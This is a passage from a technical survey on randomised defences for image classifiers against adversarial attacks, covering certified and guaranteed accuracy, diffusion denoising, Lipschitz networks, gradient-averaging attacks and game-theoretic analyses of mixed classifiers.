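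The measured accuracy has a statistical error, unlike the gap bound, which is a theorem about the noise. One answer per image is enough to keep this error small. Each pair of a test image and a noise draw is an independent trial that succeeds with probability $1 - \mathcal{R}(m)$. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 10,000 trials, the true accuracy is at most 0.012 below the measured accuracy, with 95% confidence. Allowing for this error lowers the TV guarantee from 0.441 to 0.429 and the Neyman-Pearson guarantee from 0.472 to 0.454.

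The calculation assumes that nobody used the test images to choose the network. Picking the best of six noise levels on the test set would raise the allowance from 0.012 to about 0.015. The calculation also assumes that future images come from the same distribution. The limit on the gap still holds for a different kind of photograph, but the accuracy of 0.824 may not.

### The pixel scale

The relative size of a 0.5 attack depends on whether pixel values run from −1 to 1 or from 0 to 1. Most papers on randomised smoothing use 0 to 1. Cohen and colleagues, for instance, write a radius of 0.5 as 127/255.

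Pinot and colleagues almost certainly use pixel values from −1 to 1. Their 2022 paper defines images that way, and their 2019 paper says that all its noise levels and attack sizes refer to that range. The size of their $\ell_\infty$ attacks also fits. An attack of 0.06 is 7.7 steps on the 0-to-255 scale if pixel values run from −1 to 1, close to the usual benchmark of 8, but 15.3 steps if they run from 0 to 1.

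Two details suggest otherwise. The 2022 discussion of covering numbers describes the set of images as $[0,1]^d$, and the 2019 description of one attack includes a formula whose output lies between 0 and 1. Both are standard formulas, probably taken unchanged from other papers.

Halving the range of the pixel values halves every distance, so the headline result, with $\alpha = \sigma = 0.5$, corresponds to an attack of size 0.25 and noise of $\sigma = 0.25$ in the units of most smoothing papers. The guaranteed accuracy stays the same because it depends only on the ratio of attack size to noise level. Below, radii and noise levels are for pixel values from 0 to 1 unless stated otherwise.

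### Guaranteed accuracy and certified accuracy

A guaranteed accuracy of 44% and a certified accuracy of 44% measure different things, even when both use the same units. Guaranteed accuracy is a lower bound on how often the classifier's random answer is right under attack, averaged over all images. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the smoothed label is right and provably cannot be changed by the attack.

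Suppose the noisy network labels an image correctly with probability $p$. With the Neyman-Pearson bound, the guaranteed accuracy is the average of $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \alpha/\sigma)$ over the images. The certified accuracy is the fraction of images with $p$ above $\Phi(\alpha/\sigma)$, which is 0.841 when $\alpha = \sigma$. The table compares three hypothetical networks that all have an accuracy of 0.824 on single draws of the noise.

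| Probability of the correct label | Guaranteed accuracy, $\alpha = \sigma$ | Certified accuracy, $\alpha = \sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.824 on every image | 0.472 | 0 |
| 0.98 on half of the images, 0.668 on the rest | 0.570 | 0.500 |
| 1 on 82.4% of the images, 0 on the rest | 0.824 | 0.824 |

If the bound is applied image by image, a certified accuracy of $C$ implies a guaranteed accuracy between $C/2$ and $(1+C)/2$, because the bound on the correct label's probability under attack is above one half for certified images and at most one half for all others. This range is wide, since a certified accuracy of 50% allows any guaranteed accuracy from 25% to 75%.

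A certificate for one image does not show that its label is correct, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking*. If a classifier is confidently wrong, the certificate only proves that it gives the same wrong label to nearby images. Zargarbashi and colleagues measured how often this happens on ImageNet. Their smoothed ResNet-50 had a certificate for 70.1% of images at radius 0.14, but its certified accuracy was 56.1%, so one certified label in five was wrong.

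A certificate is useful even for an image that someone has already attacked. If the attacked image has a certificate of radius $r$ and the attack was no larger than $r$, the original image would have received the same label.

Computing guaranteed accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set takes 10,000 passes through the network, while computing certified accuracy with 10,000 noisy copies of each image takes 100 million passes. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports a certification time of about 14 seconds per image on one graphics card, or 39 hours for the whole test set.

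### ImageNet in 2019

In 2019, Pinot and colleagues trained only one noisy network on ImageNet, with $\sigma = 0.1$ on the scale from −1 to 1, which is 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 1. Its accuracy was 0.625, compared with 0.80 for the same architecture without noise. The TV bound guarantees an accuracy of 0.242 for an attack of size 0.05, and this guarantee reaches zero at an attack size of about 0.09.

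Cohen and colleagues used noise five times as strong, with $\sigma = 0.25$, and certified 49% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5. A single random answer from their noisy network would therefore be right at least 24.5% of the time under any attack of that size, whereas the network of Pinot and colleagues has no guarantee at that radius. Despite the stronger noise, the smoothed classifier was also more accurate without an attack, at 67%, partly because it votes over many noisy copies of each image.

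### Removing the noise before classification

Cohen and colleagues train a single network both to cope with the noise and to recognise the object. Later work improved on this in two ways. In 2019, Salman and co-authors trained networks on images altered to fool the smoothed classifier. A 2020 paper, also led by Salman, introduced *denoised smoothing*, which puts a separate network in front of the classifier to remove the noise, so that the classifier can be an existing one trained on clean images.

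The certificate remains valid because the denoiser takes only the noisy image as input, so denoising is just further processing of that image. A poor denoiser lowers the label probabilities and hence the radius, but it cannot make the certificate false.

In 2022, Carlini and co-authors used diffusion models as denoisers. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step, so it is already trained to do what smoothing requires. A single denoising step is enough. In December 2025, Sun and colleagues still described this approach as the state of the art at small radii.

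The paper measures certified accuracy with off-the-shelf models and 10,000 noisy copies of each image. On CIFAR-10, the denoiser had 50 million parameters and the classifier, a vision transformer, had 87 million. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent for three noise levels. The last row shows the paper's own method, which chooses the noise level separately for each image.

| CIFAR-10 | No attack | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2 |
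|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoising, $\sigma = 0.25$ | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Diffusion denoising, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 |
| Diffusion denoising, $\sigma = 1$ | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Noise level chosen per image | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 6.7 |

The zeros come from the sampling limit, which is about $3.2\sigma$ for 10,000 copies. This approach can do better than the figures in the first three rows, as Carlini and co-authors found that fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images significantly improves the results.

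The first row has the same noise level as the best CIFAR-10 network of Pinot and colleagues, so we can compare their guaranteed accuracy at attack size 0.25. A certified radius $r$ means that the correct label has probability at least $\Phi(r/\sigma)$, and at least $\Phi(r/\sigma - 1)$ after an attack of size $\sigma = 0.25$. The second bound is 0.977 for the 35.3% of images certified at 0.75, 0.841 for another 21.7% certified at 0.5, and 0.159 for the 29.6% that are classified correctly but not certified at 0.5. Weighting these bounds by their shares of the images gives a guaranteed accuracy of at least 0.575, compared with 0.472 for the network of Pinot and colleagues in 2022. The theory is the same in both cases, and the gain comes entirely from a network that labels noisy images better.

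On ImageNet the improvement since 2019 is larger. Sun and colleagues used a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' results at the best noise level for each radius.

| ImageNet | No attack | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with noise, Cohen and colleagues | 44 to 67 | 49 | 37 | 19 |
| Diffusion denoising, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 0 |
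| Diffusion denoising, $\sigma = 1$ | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 24.0 |
| Noise level chosen per image | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 17.0 |

The ImageNet figures reported by Sun and colleagues are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests a sample of 500 test images. The standard error would then be about two percentage points, so the rise from 49% to 64.4% is clear but the smaller differences between rows are less certain.

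### Choosing the noise level for each image

With one noise level for all images, a defender has to trade guaranteed accuracy at small radii against guaranteed accuracy at large ones. Sun and colleagues found that the noise level with the largest certified radius varies greatly from image to image. But if the system chooses the noise level separately for each image, an attacker might change the image so that the system picks a different level. The usual proof would then compare two Gaussians of different widths.

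Sun and colleagues smooth the choice of noise level as well as the classification. A majority vote of a first network's outputs on noisy copies of the input selects $\sigma = 0.25$, 0.5 or 1. The noise in this step is at least as strong as any level that can be selected. Smoothing certifies a radius within which the selection cannot change. The classifier then runs with the selected noise, which gives a second certified radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the overall failure probability is bounded by the sum of the two failure probabilities. Sun and colleagues checked the proofs with the proof assistant Lean.

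On CIFAR-10, certification took 22.6 seconds per image instead of 14.1. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 45.3%, up from 39.2% for the best earlier method that adapts the noise to the image, but well below the 57.0% of diffusion denoising with a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.25. The adaptive system is useful when the defender does not know the size of the attack in advance; otherwise, one suitable noise level can do better at small radii.

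Reported figures are much higher for $\ell_1$ attacks. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 85.0% at $\ell_1$ radius 1 and 81.0% at radius 3, compared with 59.4% and 29.2% for standard smoothing with uniform noise. The new method avoids most of the sampling by replacing the network near each image with a linear approximation and calculating how noise passes through it. Standard smoothing needs no such approximation, so the two sets of figures are comparable only to the extent that the linear model describes the real network at the noise levels used.

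### Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant

One can also get certificates without any noise, by building a network whose scores provably change slowly. Let $F(x)$ be the vector of scores, and suppose it moves by at most $L$ times the $\ell_2$ distance between two images. If $y$ is the label with the top score, no attack shorter than

$$\frac{F_y(x) - \max_{j \ne y} F_j(x)}{L\sqrt{2}}$$

can change the label. The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because an attack can lower one score while raising another. With $L = 1$ and a lead of 0.5, the certified radius is 0.35. This takes one pass through the network, and the result is deterministic.

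Randomised smoothing also produces a Lipschitz classifier with a known constant, but its scores have to be estimated by sampling. If $p$ is the probability of a label under Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, then $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance. Cohen and colleagues credit this result to later work by Salman, Levine and their co-authors.

Nobody knows a good value of $L$ for an ordinary network. The product of the layers' constants is usually far too large. Ten layers that can each double the length of a vector give $L = 1{,}024$, although the directions of greatest stretch rarely line up from one layer to the next. Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they preserve the length of every vector. A network built from them, with suitable nonlinear steps in between, has $L = 1$.

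Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled such networks up to two billion parameters in *LipNeXt*. An ordinary gradient step would destroy a matrix's orthogonality, so they multiply the matrix by a small rotation instead. They approximate this rotation with the first few terms of a series and remove the accumulated error after each pass through the training data. They shift some channels by one pixel to combine information from neighbouring positions. They prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it is such a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

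The table gives their certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The radii are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255.

| Parameters and training data | No attack | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.28 | Radius 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million, CIFAR-10 only | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| 256 million, CIFAR-10 only | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| 256 million, with generated images | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
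| 512 million, with generated images | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Without extra data, the larger network is more accurate but certifies fewer images at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. Adding images from a diffusion model solves this.

On CIFAR-10, Lipschitz networks are now close to randomised smoothing in certified accuracy. At radius 0.25, which corresponds to the headline result of 2022, the largest network certifies at least 68.6% of images. At radius 0.42 it certifies 55.8%. Diffusion denoising certifies 57.0% at radius 0.5, so it certifies at least that share at 0.42. The Lipschitz network is more accurate without an attack and needs one pass per certificate instead of 10,000.

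Smoothing remains well ahead of Lipschitz networks on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues trained a separate Lipschitz network for each of two attack sizes. One certifies 41.2% of images at radius 0.14, compared with 56.1% for the much smaller smoothed ResNet-50 of Zargarbashi and colleagues. The other certifies 22.4% at radius 1, compared with 52.4% for diffusion denoising. The gap is narrowing, since earlier Lipschitz networks had reached 14.2% at radius 1. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off, but making it deeper than 64 layers did not help.

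Part of the remaining gap may be due to architecture. Smoothing works with any classifier, including vision transformers. Transformers' attention layers have no simple Lipschitz bound, so Hu and colleagues had to design a network without them.

The proofs for Lipschitz networks also assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round every intermediate result. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found false certificates from a certifier that had been formally verified. An adversary who controls the weights can produce false certificates for ordinary test images at standard attack sizes. To prevent this, Murray bounds the rounding error over the whole ball of possible attacks and allows for it in the certificate. Rounding inside the network is less of a problem for smoothing, because the proof holds for any function of the noisy image,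 including one with rounding errors. However, the noise the computer adds must still be close enough to Gaussian.

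## Attacks that take the randomness into account

The proofs give lower limits on accuracy under attack, while running an attack gives an upper limit. For a randomised classifier, that upper limit can be far too high, because the noise can make a badly designed attack much weaker than the best one.

### Averaging the gradient over draws

Most strong attacks, including PGD, repeatedly move the image a small step along the gradient of the loss. A noisy network draws new noise every time it runs, so the gradient is different each time.

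Suppose that, across draws, the derivative for one pixel value is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 5. The attacker should raise the pixel value, but a single draw gives the correct sign only 58% of the time. Averaging 10 draws gives it 74% of the time, and averaging 80 draws 96%. Using the same draw for the whole attack does not help, because PGD then finds a perturbation that fools the network for that draw, and the classifier will use a different one.

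The adversarial risk depends on the average over draws, so the attacker should follow the gradient of that average. This method is called *Expectation over Transformation* (EOT). Let $t$ be the random change to the image, such as added noise, and $\ell(z, y)$ the network's training loss on input $z$. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[\ell(t(x), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x\, \ell(t(x), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_x\, \ell(t_j(x), y).$$

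The attacker draws $k$ new transformations at every step and averages over them. According to *Stochastic Security* (2020), 10 to 30 draws were typical. The training loss is only a stand-in for the probability of error, so even a perfect average may not lead to the worst perturbation.

### What averaging did to the early defences

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. Seven of them relied on gradients that were missing, wrong or random. The paper's new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. As in the definition of adversarial risk, the attacker knew the network and the distribution of the randomness but not the particular random draw.

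Three of the broken defences were early randomised ones. Dhillon and colleagues had tested activation pruning only with single-step gradient attacks. Using ten random draws per step, Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% when each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to 0.015, and to 0% when it could change by up to 0.031.

Xie and colleagues tested their random resizing defence with an attack that used a small set of fixed patterns, and accuracy on ImageNet fell to 32.8%. They called an attack over many more patterns "computationally impossible". A later attack that averaged over fresh patterns reduced accuracy to 0%, even when success required fooling the classifier ten times out of ten.

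Guo and colleagues defended classifiers by transforming the input images, which kept accuracy above 60% in their strongest test. Some of these transformations are random and have no usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% by applying the transformations normally in the forward pass, computing gradients as if they left the image unchanged, and averaging the gradients over random draws.

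Later defences used more randomness. BaRT applies a random selection from 25 kinds of image transformation in random order, and its designers reported robust accuracy 24 times that of adversarial training. They tested it with an attack that used approximate gradients. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found that the approximation was ineffective and that the designers had overestimated BaRT's robustness.

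Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of misleading gradients, such as an attack of unlimited size that fails on some images. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that a defence can show none of these signs and still get its robustness from misleading gradients. They say misleading gradients are often the main source of robustness in networks with injected noise.

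### The 2019 measurements on CIFAR-10

In 2019, Pinot and colleagues attacked their noisy networks using 80 noise draws per step. Their PGD attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1, in 20 steps of 0.006. They also used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the shortest $\ell_2$ perturbation that changes the label. They give no maximum length for this perturbation in their supplement. The table compares their networks with one trained on attacked images, using results from the 30-step Carlini-Wagner attack.

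| Network | No attack | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.873 | 0.456 | 0.468 |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.32$ | 0.876 | 0.566 | 0.512 |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 0.824 | 0.587 | 0.489 |
| Laplace noise, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.846 | 0.589 | 0.479 |

The noisy networks did better under both attacks, but the attacks were probably too weak for a reliable comparison. An undefended network still had an accuracy of 0.384 under the same PGD attack, whereas strong attacks of this size usually bring such networks close to zero. For $\sigma = 0.5$, accuracy was still falling as the number of steps increased, from 0.694 after 10 steps to 0.587 after 20.

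The Carlini-Wagner results are also suspicious. Accuracy at $\sigma = 0.5$ rose to 0.523 when the attack used 60 steps instead of 30, although more steps should lower it. An attack with no size limit should also succeed on every image. The reason may be that the attack minimises the size of the perturbation needed to make the averaged scores favour a wrong class. If a perturbation barely achieves this, the classifier still has roughly even odds of being correct on a fresh draw of the noise. This cannot explain the accuracy of 0.468 for the adversarially trained network, which is deterministic, so the attack may also have needed more steps.

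On ImageNet, the noisy network with $\sigma = 0.1$ did better than an adversarially trained network under the Carlini-Wagner attack (0.301 versus 0.100) but much worse under PGD (0.061 versus 0.239).

Pinot and colleagues concede that averaging over many more draws would weaken their results, but add that accuracy could never fall below the proved bound. The bound covers every allowed perturbation, however the attacker found it. It concerns expected accuracy under fresh noise, so a measurement on a finite test set can fall slightly below it by chance.

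However, the bound does not guarantee the figure of 0.587. The PGD attack can have an $\ell_2$ length of up to 3.3, or 6.7 times the noise level. At that length, the TV limit is 0.999 and the guaranteed accuracy is zero, so a better attack could reduce 0.587 to almost zero without contradicting the theorem. The guarantee of 0.441 applies to $\ell_2$ attacks of size 0.5, which these experiments did not test separately.

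### Training a network to ignore the randomness

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) tested whether attackers need to average over several random draws at each step. They repeated earlier attacks on five defences with one draw per step, adjusting the number and size of the steps where necessary. The attacks still succeeded 100% of the time against random resizing, with 200 gradient computations instead of 30,000, and against activation pruning, with 500 instead of 5,000. Success rates against the other three defences were between 96.1% and 99.0%. The errors from individual draws partly cancel over many small steps, so the attack averages over draws without a separate procedure.

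Averaging gradients over several random draws helped when there was more randomness. Against randomised smoothing on ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.5$, an attack with 100 steps and 10 draws per step forced a chosen wrong label on 40.3% of images. An attack with 1,000 steps and one draw per step used the same number of gradients but succeeded on only 34.8%.

When a defence alters images with strong randomness, the network must learn to classify the altered images. Gao and colleagues argue that this training removes the protection, because a network that gives the same answer whatever the random change is no harder to attack than the network without the defence.

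*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* illustrates this with inputs on a line. The two classes are normal distributions centred on −1 and +1 with standard deviation 1, and the classifier predicts the class from the input's sign. The defence adds noise with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the attacker can move an input by at most 1. Retraining moves the decision boundary from 0 to 1 to correct for the noise's mean. The paper's supplement gives the first two columns of numbers below, and the last column is their product.

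| Classifier | Accuracy, no attack | Correct answers that survive the attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Noise, old boundary | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Noise, retrained, majority vote | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

Accuracy under attack is the same in every row. Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the third column, where noise appears to help at first, retraining removes part of the benefit and voting removes the rest. The noise appears to help only because the classifier makes more mistakes before the attack, which leaves the attacker fewer correct answers to overturn. Against a weaker attack of size 0.5, noise and retraining lower accuracy under attack from 69.1% to 63.8%.

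The same pattern appeared on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, for attacks of 8/255 per pixel value. Training on images processed by up to six BaRT transformations raised the network's accuracy without an attack above 90%, but it also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. With Gaussian noise of $\sigma \ge 0.3$, forcing a chosen wrong label was almost impossible before training and much easier afterwards.

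This does not contradict the TV bound, which holds for any network and any training method. In the example on the line, $\alpha = \sigma$ and the TV limit is 0.383. Retraining increases the adversarial gap from 0.211 to 0.260, which is still below the limit. The bound applies to a single random answer, so it does not cover the last row or the ImageNette experiments, which use a majority vote.

### Repeated attempts

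The guarantee for a randomised classifier applies to one draw. If the classifier misclassifies an attacked image with probability $q$, an attacker who submits that image $N$ times gets at least one wrong answer with probability $1 - (1-q)^N$.

| Error probability per draw | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.89 | More than 0.999 |

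The guaranteed accuracy falls just as fast. For $\alpha = \sigma = 0.5$, the Neyman-Pearson bound guarantees an accuracy of 0.472 for one draw. The guaranteed probability that all $N$ answers are right is $0.472^N$, which is 0.22 for two draws and 0.02 for five. The attacker may not need to perturb the image at all. A network that classifies each unaltered image correctly with probability 0.824 gets ten answers in a row right only 14% of the time.

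Lucas and colleagues call this the "Nag Factor", a term from research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in. It matters when attempts take little effort and carry little risk, and one success is enough. The attacker needs to see only the label and does not have to improve the input between attempts.

An experiment on CIFAR-10 used 100,000 noisy copies of each test image. The classifier labelled each copy, and the answers were sorted into groups, each of which voted on a label. This random version was compared with a fixed version that used the same noise for every prediction. As the number of attempts grew, the random version's accuracy fell below the fixed version's, even with the usual 100 copies per vote.

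### Fixed seeds and majority votes

The simplest remedy is to fix the random seed, which makes repeated attempts useless. The accuracy on a given input, averaged over possible seeds, equals that of one random draw.

Fixing the noise removes the guarantee. With one fixed noise vector $\eta_0$, the classifier is $h(x+\eta_0)$, an ordinary deterministic network that an attacker who knows $\eta_0$ can attack directly. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that randomised smoothing also loses its certificate if the attacker knows the seed, because the certificate requires noise drawn independently of the attack. Computing the seed from each image would keep the answers repeatable, but the attacker could then get a new noise draw by changing one pixel value by one step.

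In experiments by Lucas and colleagues, fixing the seed often made little difference to attacks. For smoothing, the random and fixed versions were about equally robust once a vote used at least five copies. The exception was DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model before classification. Under attack, its accuracy was 88% with fresh noise, 83% when alternating between two seeds and 67% with a single fixed seed. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from removing the noise. The 21-point difference between fresh noise and a single seed suggests that the randomness also hindered the attack.

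A majority vote over fresh draws keeps some randomness but makes errors rarer on images where the right label has a clear lead. If each draw is right with probability 0.8 under attack, a vote over 101 draws is wrong less than once in a billion votes. If that probability is 0.55, the vote is still wrong about 16% of the time, and an attacker who tries ten times has about a 0.8 probability of causing at least one error. The vote also takes 101 passes through the network instead of one. Using a fixed set of draws would make the vote repeatable, but for attacks on every pixel, the derandomisation theory described earlier requires an impractical number of draws.

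### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

DiffPure shows how much a reported accuracy can depend on the attack. Its designers reported 70.64% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned the numerical method they used to compute gradients through the diffusion model. *ADBM* (2024) found 45.83% using full gradients, many steps and many random draws. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, cite a similar estimate of 46.84%, and one of 16.8% for an attacker who knows the draws.

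The last figure is for an attacker who acts after the random draw, so the estimates near 46% are the relevant ones for the adversarial risk. Liu and Wei found that the diffusion model's internal noise affects its output about 170 times as much as small changes to the input do. They argue that averaging cannot fully remove the obstacle this creates for gradient attacks. If they are right, an attacker with a better search method might reduce the accuracy further even without knowing the draw.

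Other kinds of attack do more damage. *TARO* (2026) reports that an attack which makes smooth changes across the image and averages over 20 draws reduces accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.0%, both for DiffPure with a newer diffusion model and for one-step denoising. The attack has no ordinary norm limit, so this result does not contradict the certificates for diffusion denoising, which cover only attacks within a given $\ell_2$ radius.

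BaRT has continued to do badly. In the tests reported in *DRIFT* (2025), its accuracy fell below 10% on two ImageNet architectures, while that of the paper's own defence stayed above 50%.

Tests of new randomised defences are now more thorough, but they can still overstate robustness. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) tests its defence with PGD at several strengths, a version of AutoAttack for randomised classifiers, attacks transferred from another network, and Square Attack, which uses only the classifier's scores. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 86.81% without an attack and 81.81% under Square Attack. But the PGD test averaged only five draws per step, and randomness can hinder Square Attack without making the classifier more robust.

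Randomness is more useful against attackers who cannot see inside the network and can submit only a few queries, as Gao and colleagues note in *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022). With more queries, these attackers can average out the randomness too. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) ran Square Attack with up to ten queries per step on CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded on almost 80% of images against one earlier random defence and 70% against two others. The paper's own defence, which multiplies the scores by a random factor, reduced the success rate by at least about 45%.

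Some of the newest defences against such attackers avoid randomness. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) points out that averaging reduces random variation but cannot correct a consistent error in the direction estimated from the scores. Its defence held up better than random scaling against the stronger of two adaptive attacks, although the paper notes that this result does not establish why.

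*Dashed Line Defense* (2026), which distorts the scores a classifier reports, uses a random version of its method only for the theory. In practice, an attacker could repeat one query until both possible outputs appeared. This would take three queries on average if the two outputs are equally likely, and about 100 if one has probability 0.99.

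## Whether a random classifier can beat every deterministic one

The bounds on accuracy under attack apply to a given randomised classifier, so they do not show whether a deterministic one could do just as well. To compare randomised and deterministic classifiers, researchers treat attack and defence as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. The defender chooses a classifier and the attacker chooses a perturbation for each labelled example. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. It is *pure* if neither side randomises and *mixed* if at least one does.

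### Two lines and four points

*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which mixing two classifiers lowers the adversarial risk. The data are four points in the plane, the attacker can move each by at most 1, and the defender must separate the labels with a straight line. Line A slopes down to the right, line B is its mirror image, and each classifier labels points above its line "+". The table gives the loss under attack.

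| Point | Share of data | Line A | Line B | Fair coin toss between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), label "+" | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−2.7, 1.1), label "−" | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| (2.7, 1.1), label "−" | 1/6 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (0, −2), label "−" | 1/6 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Average | | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Every straight line has an adversarial risk of at least 1/3, so tossing a coin to choose between the two lines gives a lower risk than any single line. The gain comes from the last point, which the attacker can push above either line but not above both at once.

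Gnecco Heredia and colleagues turn this into a general formula, in which the adversarial risk of a mixture is the average adversarial risk of its members minus the average *matching penny gap*. For each example, this gap is the total probability of the classifiers that the attacker could fool one at a time, minus the largest total probability of classifiers that a single perturbation can fool together. Here the gap is 1/2 at the last point and 0 elsewhere, which gives a risk of 1/3 − 1/12 = 1/4. If the members' boundaries are parallel, a perturbation that fools the more robust of two vulnerable classifiers also fools the other, so the gap is zero and mixing cannot help.

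For two classifiers, Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out in 2023 exactly when mixing helps. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the two adversarial risks and $s$ the share of data on which the attacker can fool either classifier but not both at once. A mixture beats both members if and only if $s > |R_1 - R_2|$. The best mixture is then always a fair coin toss, with adversarial risk

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(R_1 + R_2 - s).$$

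This is never less than half of the larger risk, so a robust classifier gains little from a weak partner.

Noise injection also produces a mixture of classifiers. Each noise vector $\eta$ gives a shifted copy $h(x+\eta)$ of the network $h(x)$, and drawing the noise picks one of infinitely many such copies.

### No pure equilibrium against a penalised attacker

In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) asked whether any deterministic classifier could be the best response to every attack. They studied binary classification with data that can fall anywhere in the input space and classifiers that output the sign of a continuous function.

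With an unrestricted attacker, the game can have a trivial equilibrium. If the two classes are normal distributions on a line, the attacker can move every point towards the boundary, and the defender's best boundary stays where it was. Pinot and colleagues considered this unrealistic because the attacker moves points even when doing so cannot change the answer. They therefore added a penalty for the attacker, equal to a constant $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 times either the share of data moved or the average distance moved.

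Pinot and colleagues prove that the game then has no pure equilibrium. With the first kind of penalty, the attacker's best choice is to move only the correctly classified points that can be pushed across the boundary. The strip on the "+" side of the boundary then contains no "+" data, so the defender should answer "−" there. But this moves the boundary, and the old attack is no longer the best one. They conclude that adversarial training can never produce a perfect defence, since a different attack will work against the retrained classifier.

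By their second theorem, a mixture can outperform any deterministic classifier $h_1$. The mixture uses $h_1$ most of the time and otherwise $h_2$, the defender's best response to the optimal attack on $h_1$. The two classifiers assign opposite labels near the boundary of $h_1$. Suppose the attacker incurs a penalty of 0.3 for moving a point, and the mixture uses $h_1$ with probability 0.8. The table shows the attacker's gain, after any penalty, from a "+" point in three positions.

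| Position of the "+" point | $h_1$ alone | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Right side of the boundary, within reach of it | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Right side, just out of reach | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong side, close to the boundary | 1 | 0.8 |

The second row shows why the penalty matters. Using $h_2$ exposes some points that were safe before, but attacking them would succeed only 20% of the time and incur a penalty of 0.3, so the attacker leaves them alone. In general, this works only if the probability of using $h_1$ exceeds both $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, which keeps the gain per point below $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0$, the usual definition of adversarial risk, no mixture meets the condition and the theorem does not apply.

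### Mixed equilibria

In 2021, Meunier and colleagues dropped the penalty and let both sides randomise. They proved, under mild conditions on the loss, that the lowest adversarial risk of any mixture equals the highest risk an attacker can force without knowing which classifier the defender will choose. The game therefore has at least approximate mixed equilibria, and exact ones if the defender has finitely many classifiers to mix.

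In the earlier example of $f_1$ and $f_2$ on a line, the defender's equilibrium strategy is the fair coin toss. The attacker moves the points at −1 and +1 to 0, and moves the point at 0 left or right with equal probability. Against this attack, $f_1$ and $f_2$ each have a risk of at least 3/4, which is also the adversarial risk of the coin toss.

A mixed equilibrium can exist even when randomness is unnecessary. The 3/4 result holds only if the defender is limited to $f_1$ and $f_2$. A classifier that always outputs "−" has adversarial risk 1/2, because it errs on the two "+" points and no attack can change its output.

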